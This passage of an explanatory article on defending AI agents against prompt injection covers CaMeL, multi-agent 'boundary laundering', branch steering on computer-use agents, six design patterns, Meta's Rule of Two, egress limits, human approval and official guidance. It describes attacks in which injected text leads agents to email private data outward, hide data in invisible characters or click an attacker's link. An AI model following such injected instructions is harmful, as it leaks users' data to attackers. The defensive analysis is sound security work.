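CaMeL also takes longer. *AttriGuard* (2026), which presents another rival defence, reports that the average task took 165 seconds with CaMeL on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 11 seconds without a defence. The model also read more than ten times as much text, which the customer has to pay for. People would notice the delay in a live chat, but hardly at all when waiting for an email.

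### Agents that call other agents

Many companies now divide work among several agents, with one agent giving tasks to the others. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that such a system can be insecure even if every agent uses CaMeL.

In their demonstration, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, one of which contained an injected instruction. The coordinator treated the records as untrusted, as CaMeL requires, but put the summary into its message to a notification agent. The notification agent treated that whole message as the user's request, so its planning model followed the injected instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

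The researchers call this boundary laundering. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each message one agent sends another into an instruction, which the receiving planner can read, and data, which it can't. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
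| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The table shows how often attacks succeeded in 949 tests of each combination, using a version of AgentDojo that the researchers adapted for several agents. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn that this may be due more to the benchmark's attacks than to the model.

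None of these tests used rules on data. Without such rules, Multi-CaMeL guarantees which steps the agents take, but an attacker may still be able to change a value such as an order number.

Rules are even harder to write for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A rule can restrict who receives an email, but a click might close a window or make a payment, depending on what is under the pointer. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planning model write a program with branches for many situations that might arise. These programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. The design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

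An attacker could still influence which branch of the plan ran, which the researchers call branch steering. In one demonstration, they put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan included a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the fake one and went to the attacker's website. Fixing the plan in advance doesn't prevent this because the attack adds no new step.

### Six design patterns

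CaMeL is one of several ways to separate an agent's decisions from the text it reads. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six, all based on the principle that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
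| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and doesn't see the results | Make the model pick the wrong action |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside data | Change what the planned calls contain |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Get one document misclassified |
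| Dual LLM | The planning model handles outside text only by reference | Change the text behind the reference |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change values that no rule protects |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query | Influence the query, but not the wording of the answer |

The patterns differ in how much useful work they allow. A shop could build a very safe chatbot with an action selector that only sends customers a link to their last order or to the returns form, but the chatbot couldn't discuss a damaged product.

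Several patterns leave the content of a reply open to attack. In the researchers' example, a hostile email could make an email assistant look up sensitive information and hide it in the reply as invisible characters. The reply would go to the right person at the planned time, and the user might notice nothing wrong.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues support the patterns with arguments and ten case studies, not measurements. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees as long as it relies on the current type of language model.

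### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a simpler test. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, Meta says the agent should not work on its own, and a person or another reliable check should approve its actions. An email assistant could comply by reading only messages from trusted senders, having no access to private data, or sending messages only to trusted recipients or after approval.

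The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but its last property also includes changes such as deleting a file or making a payment. Willison, writing as simonw (2025) in *New prompt injection papers*, called the rule the best practical advice available while no reliable defence exists. He also objected, both there and in an online discussion of *New prompt injection papers* (2025), that Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as safe. An agent with both can do harm without any private data, for example if it can make payments and reads a hostile website.

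Another difficulty is that the rule applies to each session separately, but an injected instruction in long-term memory can reach a later session in which the agent has different permissions. The developer would therefore have to treat stored notes as untrustworthy input too.

Meta acknowledges that a design can follow the rule and still fail, and gives no measurements of how well the rule works. The refund assistant can't do its job without all three properties, so under this rule the shop needs an approval step or some other reliable check.

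### Limits on outbound connections

A developer can restrict an agent to a list of approved domains, so that it can't send data directly to an attacker's server. But if anyone can open an account with an approved service, an attacker can collect the data there. In the Comment and Control demonstration, the attackers read the stolen secrets on GitHub, which the agent needed for its work. An approved service may also forward requests elsewhere, as the Teams preview service did in EchoLeak.

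Meta suggests a stricter limit for a travel assistant, which could open only web addresses that a trusted source returned, not ones it composed itself. This would block attacks like ShadowLeak, in which the agent put private data into the address. It would also stop the agent from using many search forms, because they put the user's words into the address.

Restricting email to internal recipients has a similar weakness. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a misled assistant could still email a colleague and ask them to approve a payment or ignore a security alert.

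The refund assistant needs to connect only to its AI gateway, the order database and Gmail. The shop should block everything else, which would stop an injected instruction from making the assistant send data to an unknown website. But the stranger's address leaves through Gmail, in an email the assistant is supposed to send. The connection to Google is encrypted, so only the email tool server, not a network rule, can check who will receive the message and what it contains.

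### Human approval

A person who reads every tool call before it runs could stop many of these attacks, but people may not keep reading. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and Debenedetti and colleagues list user fatigue as a limitation of CaMeL. Willison adds the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. These are plausible arguments and one anecdote, and none of these writers says how often people approve agents' actions without reading them.

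The rarity of hostile emails suggests why a reviewer's attention would fade. Suppose the shop answers 200 complaints a day and one in a thousand is hostile. If the reviewer spends 30 seconds on each reply, the work takes an hour and 40 minutes a day, and a hostile email arrives about once every five days, so approving replies without reading them almost always turns out fine.

A careful reviewer also needs the right information. A reply with the stranger's name and delivery address looks like an ordinary reply about a kettle, so the reviewer could spot the leak only if the screen also showed who had placed the order. Even a reviewer who read every word would miss invisible characters.

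Approval requests therefore work better when they are rare and specific. CaMeL can send an email without asking if the recipient meets the shop's rules, and ask only when the recipient is unknown. "This order belongs to someone else. Send anyway?" is much easier to answer than a general request to approve an email.

### What official guidance recommends

In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published technical advice titled *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, expects that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection. He advises them to judge a system by what an attacker could do with direct access to its tools. If that risk is unacceptable, a language model may be the wrong choice.

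He most emphasizes safeguards that don't depend on a model, and cites CaMeL and the design patterns. He also repeats a rule from an online discussion between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level.

David C recommends marking outside text as an extra obstacle to attackers, but he tells readers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection. His caution is consistent with the results of Nasr and colleagues, who broke a marking defence more than 95% of the time. David C also advises logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, ranks prompt injection first on its list of risks for applications built on language models.

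The centre also helped write the joint guidance that CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. In it, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest considering alternatives to an agent for repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes. A summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), highlights the advice to build in controls from the start and begin with lower-risk tasks.

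OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorised. It tells security teams to check on whose behalf an agent is acting.

The sources of this advice agree that limits outside the model matter, but there is less evidence for how well each one works. David C gives no figures for how much his steps reduce the risk. The best measurements are benchmark results for CaMeL and similar systems. There are good reasons to expect that lowering an agent's privileges will reduce leaks, but no study has measured by how much.

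### A safer refund assistant

The rule about privileges suits the refund assistant well. A customer may see their own orders, so the assistant should be able to see only those orders while it handles that customer's email. The shop could make these changes:

| What the assistant can do now | Change | What the shop loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Look up any order | The order tool server takes the sender's address from Gmail, not from the model, and returns only orders placed with that address | Help for people who write from another address or received the kettle as a gift |
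| Write to anyone | The email tool server replies only to the address on the order | Copies to a partner, the courier or the manufacturer |
| Put links and images in replies | The email tool server removes them, apart from links in the shop's own templates | Links to helpful pages on other sites |
| Remember earlier complaints | Each email starts with an empty memory | Noticing that several kettles from one batch arrived cracked |

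If the customer with order 48213 now asks for order 48212, the model may still be misled and write the call. The order tool server finds that someone else placed the order and returns nothing. The failed lookup goes into the log and may be the first sign of an attack. The ownership check must also fail closed, so that the server returns nothing if it cannot confirm who placed the order.

Someone could forge the sender's address to impersonate another customer, but the reply goes to the address on the order. The real customer would receive it, and the forger would learn nothing.

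The assistant then can't read other customers' data while it writes routine replies, so those replies don't need approval to protect that data. A person should still approve anything that costs money or can't easily be undone, such as a refund or a replacement sent to a new address. Gift recipients and people with a new email address could go to staff, who can ask for proof of purchase.

The shop could go further and use CaMeL, but the assistant would lose some flexibility. The planning model would have to prepare for complaints it has not read, with branches for breakages, late parcels and wrong colours. If a customer asked for something the plan didn't include, such as splitting a refund between two cards, the assistant couldn't add a step and would have to pass the email to a person.

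None of these limits controls what the assistant says about the customer's own order. An injected note could still lead it to promise a free kettle or insult the customer in a reply that goes to the right address and contains no private data. The shop could use fixed wording for any promise about money, but it would still have to read the replies or accept some risk of an embarrassing one.
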